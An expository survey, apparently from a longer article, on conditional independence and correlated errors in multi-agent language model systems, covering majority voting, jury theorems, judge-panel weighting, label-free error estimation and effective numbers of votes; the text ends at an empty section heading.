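# Conditional independence in multi-agent language model systems: its use as a baseline and how violations are diagnosed

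## What conditional independence means and where it is assumed

A multi-agent language model system puts a question to several language models, or to one model several times, and combines the replies. Examples include majority votes, debates, panels of models that grade other models' work, and routers that decide which model to ask next. The system's reliability depends heavily on how often its members fail on the same question, which is harder to measure than each member's own failure rate. The standard simplifying assumption is conditional independence, which means that someone who already knows some fact X learns nothing more about one member's answer from seeing another's.

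Designers use the assumption to predict how reliable a system will be. Researchers who study how similar models are use it as a null model, which describes agents with nothing in common beyond X. They treat agreement above what the null model predicts as a sign of shared error. Both uses depend heavily on what X stands for, which papers do not always state.

### Agents, items and errors

An agent here is a model, or one sample from a model, together with its prompt and settings. Two replies from the same model to the same prompt therefore count as two agents. An item is one question, claim or case that all the agents judge. For an item with a known correct answer, each agent has an error indicator, which equals 1 if the agent is wrong and 0 if it is right. An agent's error rate is the average of this indicator over items.

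The error correlation between two agents, also called phi (φ), is the ordinary Pearson correlation between their error indicators over a set of items. It is 0 when their errors coincide as often as chance would have it, 1 when they err on exactly the same items, and negative when one tends to be right where the other is wrong. Together with the error rates p₁ and p₂ it determines how often both agents are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the relation for pairs of models that judge false claims:

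P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint error that independent agents would produce, and the second is the surplus due to correlation. The surplus can be large. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent agents are both wrong on 0.5% of items, but this rises to 5% if the weaker agent repeats every error of the stronger one. Even then φ is only about 0.69, because agents with unequal error rates cannot err on exactly the same items. A value of φ therefore means little without the two error rates.

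### From independence to conditional independence

Two agents' errors are independent if the probability that both are wrong equals p₁ × p₂. Conditional independence given X applies the same product rule separately within each value x that X can take:

P(both wrong | X = x) = P(agent 1 wrong | X = x) × P(agent 2 wrong | X = x)

With more agents the product runs over all of them, and it has to hold for every pattern of right and wrong answers.

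Agents' errors can be independent given the item but still correlated across the whole test. Suppose half the items in a test are easy and half are hard, and each agent is right 90% of the time on easy items and 40% of the time on hard ones. On any given item, the agents' answers are independent. Each agent errs on 35% of items overall, the average of 10% and 60%. If errors were also independent across the whole test, two agents would both err on 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%, of items. They actually both err on 18.5%, the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.6. The correlation between their errors is about 0.27, although neither agent has influenced the other.

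The agents' errors are correlated because one agent's error is evidence about the item's difficulty. If one agent is wrong, the odds are six to one that the item is hard, and the other agent's chance of error rises to 53%. If the first agent is right, that chance falls to 25%. Once it is known whether the item is hard, the first agent's result no longer changes the other's chance of error.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives the general formula for repeated calls to one model. The error correlation equals the variance of the success rate across items, divided by the mean success rate times one minus that mean. In the example, this is 0.0625 / (0.65 × 0.35). For two different agents, the numerator becomes the covariance of their item-by-item error rates plus any covariance within a single item. The within-item covariance in the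 example is zero, so the whole correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard items.

### Four claims under one name

Philosophers found the same ambiguity in work on human juries. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence: unconditional, conditional on the true state of the world, conditional on all the common causes of the opinions, and conditional on the "problem", meaning the true state and the common causes together. Work on language models needs a slightly different list, because researchers now also condition on item difficulty separately.

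**Outright independence** allows agents to differ only in accuracy. It rules out any variation between items that raises or lowers several agents' error rates together. The assumption concerns agents' errors and would rarely be credible for their answers because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, one competent juror's vote of "guilty" makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so more likely that the next competent juror votes the same way.

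*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a company paper on enterprise reliability, explicitly assumes outright independence, so that if each call errs with probability p, two calls both err with probability p². It justifies this by noting that the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, and later considers relaxing the assumption. But different seeds can at most make errors independent on a given item. The agents in the easy-and-hard example have completely separate randomness, yet they fail together 1.5 times as often as p² predicts.

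**Independence given the true answer** lets an agent's error rate differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no, so it allows for agents biased toward one answer. For the votes J₁ to Jₖ of k judges and a true label Y, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write it as P(J₁, …, Jₖ | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(Jₖ | Y). For example, two agents inclined to say yes might each be wrong on 5% of true claims and 35% of false ones. If the two kinds of claim are equally common and the agents' votes satisfy the formula, their errors still have a correlation of 0.14 over the whole set, because both agents are wrong more often on false claims.

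The formula does not account for shared difficulty among items with the same true answer. If the hard items in the earlier example are spread evenly over yes and no, holding the true answer fixed does not change the correlation, which is still 0.27 among the yes items alone.

**Independence given the true answer and item difficulty** removes that part. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) contrast it with the simplest null model in the literature, which uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and predicts that they agree at the rate p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In the easy-and-hard example, with yes-or-no items, that baseline predicts agreement on 54.5% of items, but the agents agree on 67%. An analyst using it would report excess similarity that disappears after allowing for difficulty.

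The gap can be much wider than this. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a language model observe players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer what each player believes. A statistical model that accounts only for the language model's accuracy and how hard each player's beliefs are to infer already predicts 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as outright independence would.

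Difficulty in this sense is a single scale, which assumes that all agents find the same items hard. This assumption fails when agents specialise. Suppose half the hard items are legal and half are arithmetical. Two agents from one developer answer 70% of the legal items and 10% of the arithmetical items correctly, while two agents from another developer do the reverse. Every hard item then has an average success rate of 40%, so all appear equally difficult. Yet errors on these items have a correlation of about 0.38 between agents from the same developer and −0.38 between agents from different developers.

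**Independence given the item itself** can hold even in this case, because each agent may have its own success rate on each item. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) rely on it to decide which model to query next and when to stop. To test this assumption, they gave eight classifiers 20 prompts from a safety dataset, 100 times each. Within a prompt, the correlations between two classifiers' answers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, while across prompts they reached 0.69. A test at the 5% level rejected joint independence of all eight classifiers on one of the 20 prompts, as expected by chance alone.

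A much larger study supports the result of the twenty-prompt test. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They measured each error in orders of magnitude, with its sign, so their correlations concern the size and direction of errors and are not φ. The errors of two samples from the same model correlated at 0.906 across items. After they subtracted the average error for the item and the experimental run, the correlation between teammates was between −0.010 and 0.032.

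These results support independence given the item, but this is a fairly weak claim. Separate calls to a model draw fresh random numbers, so this independence nearly follows from how sampling works. Liu notes that it could still fail if a server reuses hidden state between calls, one call feeds back into the next, or decoding uses correlated random streams. The claim also doesn't specify how success rates vary from item to item, and the joint failure rate over a whole test depends on that variation.

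According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), independence is plausible only when many facts are held fixed, but holding that many fixed makes better-than-even accuracy implausible. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for majority voting, requires both. In the easy-and-hard example, the agents are independent given the item, but on half the items they are wrong more often than right.

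Calling models "conditionally independent" is meaningless without naming the variable being conditioned on. Jo and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of right and wrong answers among m models, however strongly correlated, some hidden variable with at most 2ᵐ values makes the models conditionally independent. One such variable is the complete list of which models are right on the item. Given that list, each model's correctness is fixed, so the product rule holds trivially.

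### Where the assumption enters practice

Majority voting over repeated samples is the most direct use of the assumption. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, just over a million moves, to its own agent and sampled answers until one led by three votes. They planned the run with a formula that assigns every move the same success rate and treats the samples as independent. If the formula were accurate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. These double errors were much more common when the system accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and became less common when it discarded such replies. The run finished without an error, so the assumption, though not strictly true, was good enough for planning on a task where single errors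 were rare and the agents had the solution strategy in their prompts.

A majority vote across different models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. If 15 voters were independent and each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option.

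Judge panels, in which several models grade the same output, usually rely on the assumption that the judges' votes are independent given the true answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that, under this assumption, the best possible rule is a weighted majority vote whose weights depend only on each judge's own error rates. Two agreeing judges then count as two separate pieces of evidence. If they share training data, architecture or prompt wording, the second vote may add very little, and the effective number of votes is smaller than the number of judges.

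Setting the weights requires estimates of accuracy, but often nobody has the correct answers. The third use of conditional independence is to estimate accuracy without labels. If two agents with the same error rate e judge yes-or-no items and err independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate (1 − e)² + e². An analyst can observe the agreement rate and solve for e. Dawid and Skene published a fuller method in 1979 for several observers with different error rates, which also assumes independence given the true answer. When agents share errors, these methods underestimate the error rate. The agents in the easy-and-hard example agree on 67% of items, which gives an estimated error rate of 21%, but the true rate is 35%. Gorbett and colleagues also object that these estimators' independence assumption fails when models share errors.

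Designers who split a task among agents often multiply the agents' reliabilities to get the reliability of the whole. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that this requires the second agent's success to be independent of what happened inside the first, given an acceptable handoff. They tested this condition with two copies of one model in a two-agent handoff. Both copies failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed, and the correlation between their errors was 0.916.

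When agents' successes are positively correlated, assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every agent to succeed and overestimates the reliability of one that needs only one success. If both agents in the easy-and-hard example must succeed, the system works 48.5% of the time, more than the 42.25% that multiplying their success rates would give. If the second agent is a backup and one success is enough, the system fails 18.5% of the time instead of the 12.25% expected under independence.

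Split tasks also show that holding the true answer fixed can make independent judgments dependent. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon, and a separate observer watches each house. The observers share no evidence. If no meeting takes place but the first observer expects one, then the first suspect has presumably left home, so the second has presumably stayed in, and the second observer presumably expects no meeting. Language model agents that each read a different part of a file are in a similar position whenever the correct conclusion depends on the parts jointly.

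### Where dependence comes from

Correlated errors can have at least four origins, and a single value of φ does not reveal which is at work.

**Shared items** alone can make agents' errors correlate, as the easy-and-hard example shows. Ambiguous wording, obscure facts and misleading evidence can lead agents with nothing else in common to err on the same items. A wrong answer key can also make correct agents appear to err together. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their items as possible key errors, but removing those items changed the average error per item across models by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main cause in their data.

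Shared training or ancestry gives agents the same gaps in knowledge and misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture. For numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish models of the same family from other pairs. Ancestry is also hard to separate from difficulty. If an item is hard for every model in a pool because they all learned from similar text, adjusting for difficulty also removes part of the effect of shared training.

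**Shared inputs or prompts** affect every agent that receives them. In the estimation data, some runs used a different version of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the item average and ignored the run, the correlation between teammates rose to as much as 0.65 for one model. "Given the item" therefore has to include the exact wording the agents received as well as the underlying question.

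*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates the effect of a shared source from that of a shared model. Each agent reads the same source, whose own error has variance σ², and adds a reading error with variance ν². Reading errors have correlation γ between agents built on the same base model. As the number of agents grows, the variance of their average falls towards a limit of σ² + γν². Adding agents or varying their prompts more changes neither term. A second source would reduce the σ² term, while a different base model could reduce only the γν² term.

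**Communication** is the only origin in which one agent's answer helps cause another's. Secret ballots and separate calls prevent it, while debate and sequential review introduce it on purpose. Communication also breaks independence given the item, whereas the other three origins preserve it as long as the item includes everything the agents were shown. If an agent reads another's reply before answering, that reply still helps predict the agent's answer, however much an analyst knows about the question.

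## Theory: what follows if agents err independently

If agents err independently given the true answer, a large enough group of mediocre agents becomes almost infallible, a short formula gives the right weight for each agent's vote, and an analyst can estimate error rates without knowing any correct answers. The agents must also be right more often than not, under the same conditions that make them independent.

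### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its usual assumptions: all voters are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each picks one of two options. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd number of voters is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

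When agents err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises quickly with the number of agents. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, a vote of nine 90.1% and a vote of fifteen 95.0%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would reach a wrong majority about once in eight billion decisions.

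To see why accuracy rises, suppose two agents join a group of 2m + 1. They can change the outcome only if the existing majority is a single vote and both newcomers side against it. They may rescue a wrong majority or overturn a right one. If each agent is right with probability p, the chance of a rescue exceeds the chance of an upset by

C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which m agents are in the minority. The expression is positive whenever p is above one half. For a single agent with p = 0.7, m is 0 and the gain is 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, which is the step from 0.7 to 0.784. That accuracy also approaches 1 follows from the law of large numbers. As independent votes accumulate, the share of right votes settles at 70%, and 70% is a majority.

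The same proof works if the votes are independent only conditional on some X, provided that the agents are right more than half the time at every value of X. If X is the true answer, they must be right more than half the time both when the answer is yes and when it is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very specific claims can violate this condition. Climate experts asked whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees will usually be right to say no, but most of them may well also say no when the true answer is yes.

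Later theorists relaxed the other assumptions. Agents may differ in accuracy, and according to the encyclopedia, a majority vote still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows if their average accuracy is above one half. But adding less accurate agents can then make the result worse. If an agent with accuracy 0.9 is joined by two with accuracy 0.6, their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time. With more than two options, the correct answer does not need half the votes, as long as each agent is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. For numerical estimates, the median is the natural counterpart of the majority vote. It is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low (Dietrich and List 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*).

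### How much each vote should count

If one strong agent can beat a vote that includes it, equal votes are wasteful. Under independence given the true answer, Bayes' rule gives the best alternative. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and agent i is right with probability pᵢ whichever is true. A yes vote from this agent is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the answer is yes as it is if the answer is no. Since the votes are independent given the answer, these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add. The best rule gives each agent the weight

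wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and picks the answer with the greater total. No rule can be right more often, because this one always chooses the answer that is more probable given all the votes.

With natural logarithms, an agent of accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and an agent of accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. At least six of the weaker agents must agree to outvote the stronger one. An agent that guesses at random has a weight of zero, and an agent that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

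When an agent's accuracy depends on the true answer, its yes and no votes have different weights. For example, an agent that errs on 5% of true claims and 35% of false ones is 2.7 times as likely to vote yes on a true claim as on a false one (0.95/0.35), but 13 times as likely to vote no on a false claim as on a true one (0.65/0.05). One no vote therefore outweighs two yes votes from such agents.

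If all agents are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a simple majority, and confidence in the result depends only on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. Two advisers who agree warrant the same confidence as the 8 to 6 split, since their margin is also two.

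Multiplying the agents' odds gives the wrong result when they share errors. If two agents with accuracy 0.9 agree, multiplying gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of their answer, but if the second agent only repeats the first, the correct odds are still 9 to 1. Better estimates of each agent's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because both agents have an accuracy of 0.9 whether or not the second copies the first.

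### Recovering error rates without labels

The weights depend on accuracies, which an analyst without correct answers must infer from agreement rates. Two agents are enough if their error rates are equal, but unequal rates require a third. Suppose three agents err independently on yes-or-no items, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. If a₁₂ is the rate at which the first two agree, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

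and the same relation holds for the other two pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If the agreement rates are 74% for agents 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3, the error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%. The mirror image, 90%, 80% and 70%, fits equally well, so the analyst also has to assume that the agents are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method extends this idea to many agents, to more than two possible answers and to error rates that depend on the true answer. It usually starts from the majority vote as a provisional answer to each item and then alternates between two steps:

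1. **Counting errors.** Taking the current probabilities of the true answers as given, it estimates how often each agent gives each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. It also estimates how common each true answer is.
2. **Inferring answers.** Taking those error rates as given, it applies Bayes' rule to each item. It multiplies the probabilities of all the agents' votes under each possible true answer and so obtains new probabilities for the answers.

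The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The method then returns both the agents' error rates and a probability for every answer.

When agents share errors, the step that infers answers produces overconfident probabilities, because it multiplies the votes' probabilities as if each vote were separate evidence. The step that counts errors weights its counts by these inferred probabilities. It would give correct error rates if the probabilities were correct, but overconfident ones distort the error rates, which are then used in the next round.

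When one agent copies another, the method can get every agent's error rate wrong. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, but the second copies the first, while the third errs independently. The majority answer is then always the one the first two agents give. Counting errors against that answer gives those two an error rate of 0% and the third a rate of 32%, which is how often it disagrees with them. The true rate for all three is 20%. When the method next infers the answers, the third agent has no influence, so the answers do not change and the method stops. More data would not correct the estimates, because they already fit the pattern of votes perfectly.

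### The tension between independence and accuracy

Exact copies are an extreme case. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a more ordinary one, in which a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The advisers all use the same theories to interpret the same data, which makes the banks look healthier than they are. Their errors are therefore correlated even given that a recession is coming, as in the easy-and-hard example.

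Their remedy relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which events that do not influence each other become independent once all their common causes are fixed. Assuming independence is therefore most defensible when it is conditional on the whole problem, which for language models would include the true answer, the exact prompt and whatever the agents' training has in common.

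Once the whole problem is fixed, however, the theorem's other premise, competence, becomes doubtful. Economists may well be right about most yes-or-no questions in economics, but it is much less plausible that they are more likely right than wrong on every question, including those where the evidence points the wrong way. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, traces the theorem's apparent plausibility to a shift between two notions of probability. Competence is plausible for a question drawn at random from a large class, and independence is plausible for one fixed question, but the theorem needs both to hold under the same notion of probability.

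Dietrich adds that nobody can check competence on a fixed question without already knowing the answer. If the evidence pushes voters strongly toward yes, their accuracy is either very high or very low, depending on whether yes is correct. Likewise, if a model answers yes in 60% of repeated samples, its accuracy on that item is either 0.6 or 0.4, and drawing more samples does not help to decide which.

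Dietrich argues that voters are competent on average over a natural class of questions, because voters who are usually wrong would eventually notice and start reversing their judgments. A defender of the theorem can't use the same argument to show competence on each question, because the voters would have to know which of their judgments to reverse.

A better reply is that some groups can produce new evidence as they grow. Dietrich and Spiekermann's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Each additional doctor contributes new evidence instead of another interpretation of the old. If the patient's true condition were the only common cause of the results, the classical theorem would apply in full. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that even this case meets that condition, since something in the patient's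 physiology might make all the tests unreliable. For language models, the reply could work only where agents gather their own evidence, because agents that answer the same prompt from memory just contribute further interpretations.

Other theorists have tried to keep the optimistic conclusions while allowing some dependence. According to the encyclopedia, Sven Berg has a theorem in which larger groups are still more reliable, and Marcus Pivato has one in which accuracy still approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the first conclusion but object to the second, because they think a theorem that makes huge groups infallible is best read as an argument against its own premises. Krishna Ladha's theorem is closer to their view. Apart from some technical conditions, it assumes only that an observer cannot tell the voters apart. Majorities are then more reliable than individuals, but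 except in extreme cases their accuracy does not approach certainty as the group grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem still assumes that votes are independent given the whole problem, but it weakens the competence premise. Voters' accuracy may fall below 0.5 on some problems, as long as an accuracy of 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, 0.9 is at least as common as 0.1, and so on for every pair equally far above and below 0.5. Majority accuracy then still rises with group size or stays level, but its limit is below 1 unless voters' accuracy is above 0.5 on practically every problem.

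### Where repeated voting ends up

The easy-and-hard example from the previous section violates even this weaker premise, because agents have an accuracy of 0.4 on half the items and 0.6 on none. A single agent is right on 65% of items, a majority vote of three agents on 66.2%, and a majority vote of nine on 63.3%. As the group grows further, its accuracy tends to 50%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy items and wrong on hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a starker example, with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.49, in which a single voter is right 74% of the time and very large groups only about half the time.

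The formula for adding two agents explains why accuracy first rises and then falls. Going from one agent to three raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the easy items and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easy items and subtracts 3.5 on the hard ones. These changes shrink quickly when p(1 − p) is small, and it is 0.09 on the easy items but 0.24 on the hard ones. Accuracy on the hard items therefore keeps falling after accuracy on the easy items has almost stopped rising.

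Accuracies equally far from one half, such as 0.6 and 0.4, have the same value of p(1 − p), so gains on one can offset losses on the other at every group size. The weaker premise therefore compares them in pairs. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn in *Independent Opinions?* that a simple majority of easy items is not enough. If 60% of the items in the example were easy, a single agent would be right 70% of the time and a very large group only 60%.

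If agents draw their answers to an item independently from the same distribution, each answer's share of the vote converges to its probability as the number of votes grows. The most probable answer therefore wins in the limit, and accuracy on the item tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. If the correct answer is one of k answers tied for most probable, accuracy tends to 1/k. Over a test with no such ties, average accuracy tends to the share of items on which the correct answer is the most probable one.

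Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, state this limit for repeated samples from one model, and found that predictions from conditional independence matched measured voting accuracy to within 0.5 points on average. They also bound the possible gain or loss. For yes-or-no items with mean accuracy p̄, and an error correlation of ρ between samples,

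|limit − p̄| ≤ 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

Unlimited voting changes the accuracy on an item by p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, which is at most 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all items is p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), where p̄ is the mean accuracy and ρ is the correlation. With a mean accuracy of 65% and a correlation of 0.9, unlimited voting therefore changes accuracy by less than five points in either direction.

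With more than two options, the outcome depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose the agents are still right 40% of the time on hard items, but the other 60% of their answers are divided equally among three wrong options. The correct answer then leads each wrong one by 40% to 20%, so accuracy over the whole test tends to 100% instead of 50%. A designer who knows only the agents' accuracy can't tell which case applies.

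The limit also applies only to voting, and the right answer may appear among the samples much more often than a vote selects it. In the yes-or-no example, at least one of nine agents is right on 99.5% of items, while the majority is right on 63.3%. A system that can reliably check answers, such as by running the code that a model wrote, could come close to 99.5%.

Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness as majority voting. If there are many agents and the method starts from the majority vote, it would treat the majority's answer as correct on every item in the easy-and-hard test. It would then estimate an error rate of 10% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones, or 25% overall, when the true overall rate is 35%.

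### Agents that may abstain

Letting unreliable agents abstain can improve a vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for this case. Each agent first does a series of practice tasks and learns after each one whether it was right. From this record it computes the probability that its accuracy exceeds one half, and it votes on the final task only if that probability passes a threshold. An agent that starts with no opinion about its accuracy, and then gets three tasks right and two wrong, would compute a probability of about 66%, so it would vote under a threshold of 50% but not under one of 75%.

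Karge derives a lower bound on the chance that the remaining voters reach a correct majority, and shows that Condorcet's convergence to certainty extends to this setting. Unlike the classical theorem, the result lets agents differ in accuracy and abstain. But it still assumes that agents err independently given the true answers, and that each agent has a single accuracy for all tasks of a given kind. The procedure therefore filters out weak agents but not hard items. In the easy-and-hard example, every agent would correctly learn that it is right 65% of the time, so it would vote on every item, including those where it is usually wrong. Abstention would help there only if agents could also recognise the hard items.

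### What the baseline is good for

The independence baseline is useful even when agents don't err independently, most simply as a reference value. Sasahara and colleagues use it to calculate how much disagreement to expect from a panel that is working well. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Frequent disagreement is therefore not evidence that a panel has failed, and a panel whose members rarely disagree may be less diverse than it looks.

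Agents that rarely disagree may also just have been given easy questions. Five agents with 65% accuracy would be unanimous on 12% of items if their errors were independent across the whole test. In the easy-and-hard example, they are unanimous on 34%. Sasahara and colleagues therefore count a shortage of disagreement as evidence of dependence only after adjusting for item difficulty and differences in accuracy.

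Independence can also be tested as a hypothesis, because it makes precise predictions about how often agents agree, err together or split in a given way. The interpretation of a rejection depends on which version was tested, since shared difficulty can violate independence given the true answer but not independence given the item. If a small test finds no violation, that is weak evidence for independence, especially when joint errors are rare.

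Independence is a useful first model because it needs very little data. Describing how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs among 15 agents takes 32,767 numbers, far more than a test of a few thousand items could estimate reliably. If the agents are fully independent, it takes only 15, one error rate per agent. These are enough to plan roughly how many samples to draw, or to check whether voting could reach a target accuracy. The model is least trustworthy for the probability that all agents fail together, because it calculates this as a product of many small numbers, and even a modest amount of shared error can make the true probability much higher.

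Separate samples from one model under fixed settings can be exactly independent given the item, and Sasahara and colleagues treat the binomial formulas as an exact law in this case. The formulas need the model's accuracy on the particular item, which is usually unknown, rather than its average over a benchmark. For example, take a majority vote over 14 samples, with ties broken at random. If accuracy is 0.7 on every item, the samples are slightly more likely to include at least two correct and two incorrect answers than the vote is to be correct. If accuracy is 0.51 on half the items and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but a correct vote is now more likely than such a split.

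## Theory: what changes when errors are dependent

When agents tend to make the same errors, adding more agents soon stops reducing the variance of their vote. The loss of accuracy is harder to predict, because two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair of agents, yet differ greatly in how often their votes are correct.

### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

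Suppose that each of N agents errs with probability p, and that every pair of agents has the same error correlation, r. The share of agents that are wrong varies from item to item. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives its variance as follows:

1. Each agent's error indicator has variance p(1 − p), so the N agents contribute N × p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of errors.
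2. Each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of a sum counts every pair twice, which adds N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p).
3. The share of wrong agents is the number of errors divided by N, so its variance is the total divided by N².

The result is

Var(share wrong) = p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

With independent agents, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which is the effective number of votes:

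N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. Leslie Kish described it in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters, such as households, whose members tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits Kish and applies the formula to a panel of nine language model judges, finding that their votes are worth about two independent ones.

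For nine agents with a correlation of r = 0.39, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so the nine votes are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.18, independent votes. Twenty such agents are equivalent to 2.38 independent votes, and a hundred to 2.52. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of judge panels, calls this ceiling a saturation law. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, express the same limit in terms of the variance, which never falls below r × p(1 − p) however many agents vote.

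The formula assumes equal error rates, but the correlations may differ from pair to pair, in which case r is their average. Suppose nine agents form three sets of three exact copies, with no correlation between sets. Nine of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the others have 0, so r is 0.25 and the effective number is 3, which matches the number of independent sets. Each further independent set would add a whole effective vote, so the effective number could exceed the ceiling of 1/r = 4. That ceiling holds only if added agents are as correlated with the existing agents as those agents are with one another.

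The correlation must also be measured between errors, or between votes on items with the same true answer. Accurate agents' votes correlate because they all track the truth. If agents are right 90% of the time, err independently, and face equally many yes and no items, their errors have a correlation of 0 but their votes have a correlation of 0.64. Putting 0.64 into the formula would make nine independent votes count as about 1.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by computing the design effect separately for each true answer. In its pooled data, two models that reason by default appeared to have much more correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappeared when the items were separated by true answer.

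### From variance to accuracy

The effective number of votes describes how much the share of wrong agents varies. A majority vote fails when that share exceeds one half, but its variance alone does not determine how often this happens.

The effective number of votes can lead us to overestimate or underestimate a majority vote's accuracy. In the easy-and-hard example, where agents are right on 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, r is 0.27 and the ceiling is about 3.6 effective votes. Three independent agents with the same average accuracy, 65%, would reach a correct majority 71.8% of the time, but the actual majority's accuracy tends to 50% as the group grows, as the previous section showed. If agents are instead right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, their average accuracy is 75%, r is 0.21 and the ceiling is 4.7 effective votes. A majority of five independent agents with 75%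 accuracy would be right 89.6% of the time, but the actual majority's accuracy tends to 100% as the group grows, because most agents are right on both kinds of item.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge.

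A little positive correlation lowers majority accuracy if agents are usually right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves this for a model in which one shared random factor shifts all the agents' votes. Adding a little correlation to independent votes makes a majority less likely to accept when accepting is right and more likely to accept when it is wrong. This happens because majority accuracy falls more on harder items than it rises on easier ones. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on every item have a majority accuracy of 78.4%. If they are instead right 80% of the time on half the items and 60% on the rest, majority accuracy is 89.6% on the first half and 64.8% on the second, for an average of 77.2%.

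Stronger correlation can have the opposite effect. Suppose three agents are always wrong on the same 20% of items and are each right 75% of the time, independently, on the rest. Each agent is right on 60% of items overall, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375. Their majority vote is right on 67.5% of items, compared with 64.8% for independent agents of the same accuracy. Half of each agent's errors fall on the items that all three always get wrong, so fewer fall on the items where the majority can be right.

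### Opinion leaders and shared influences

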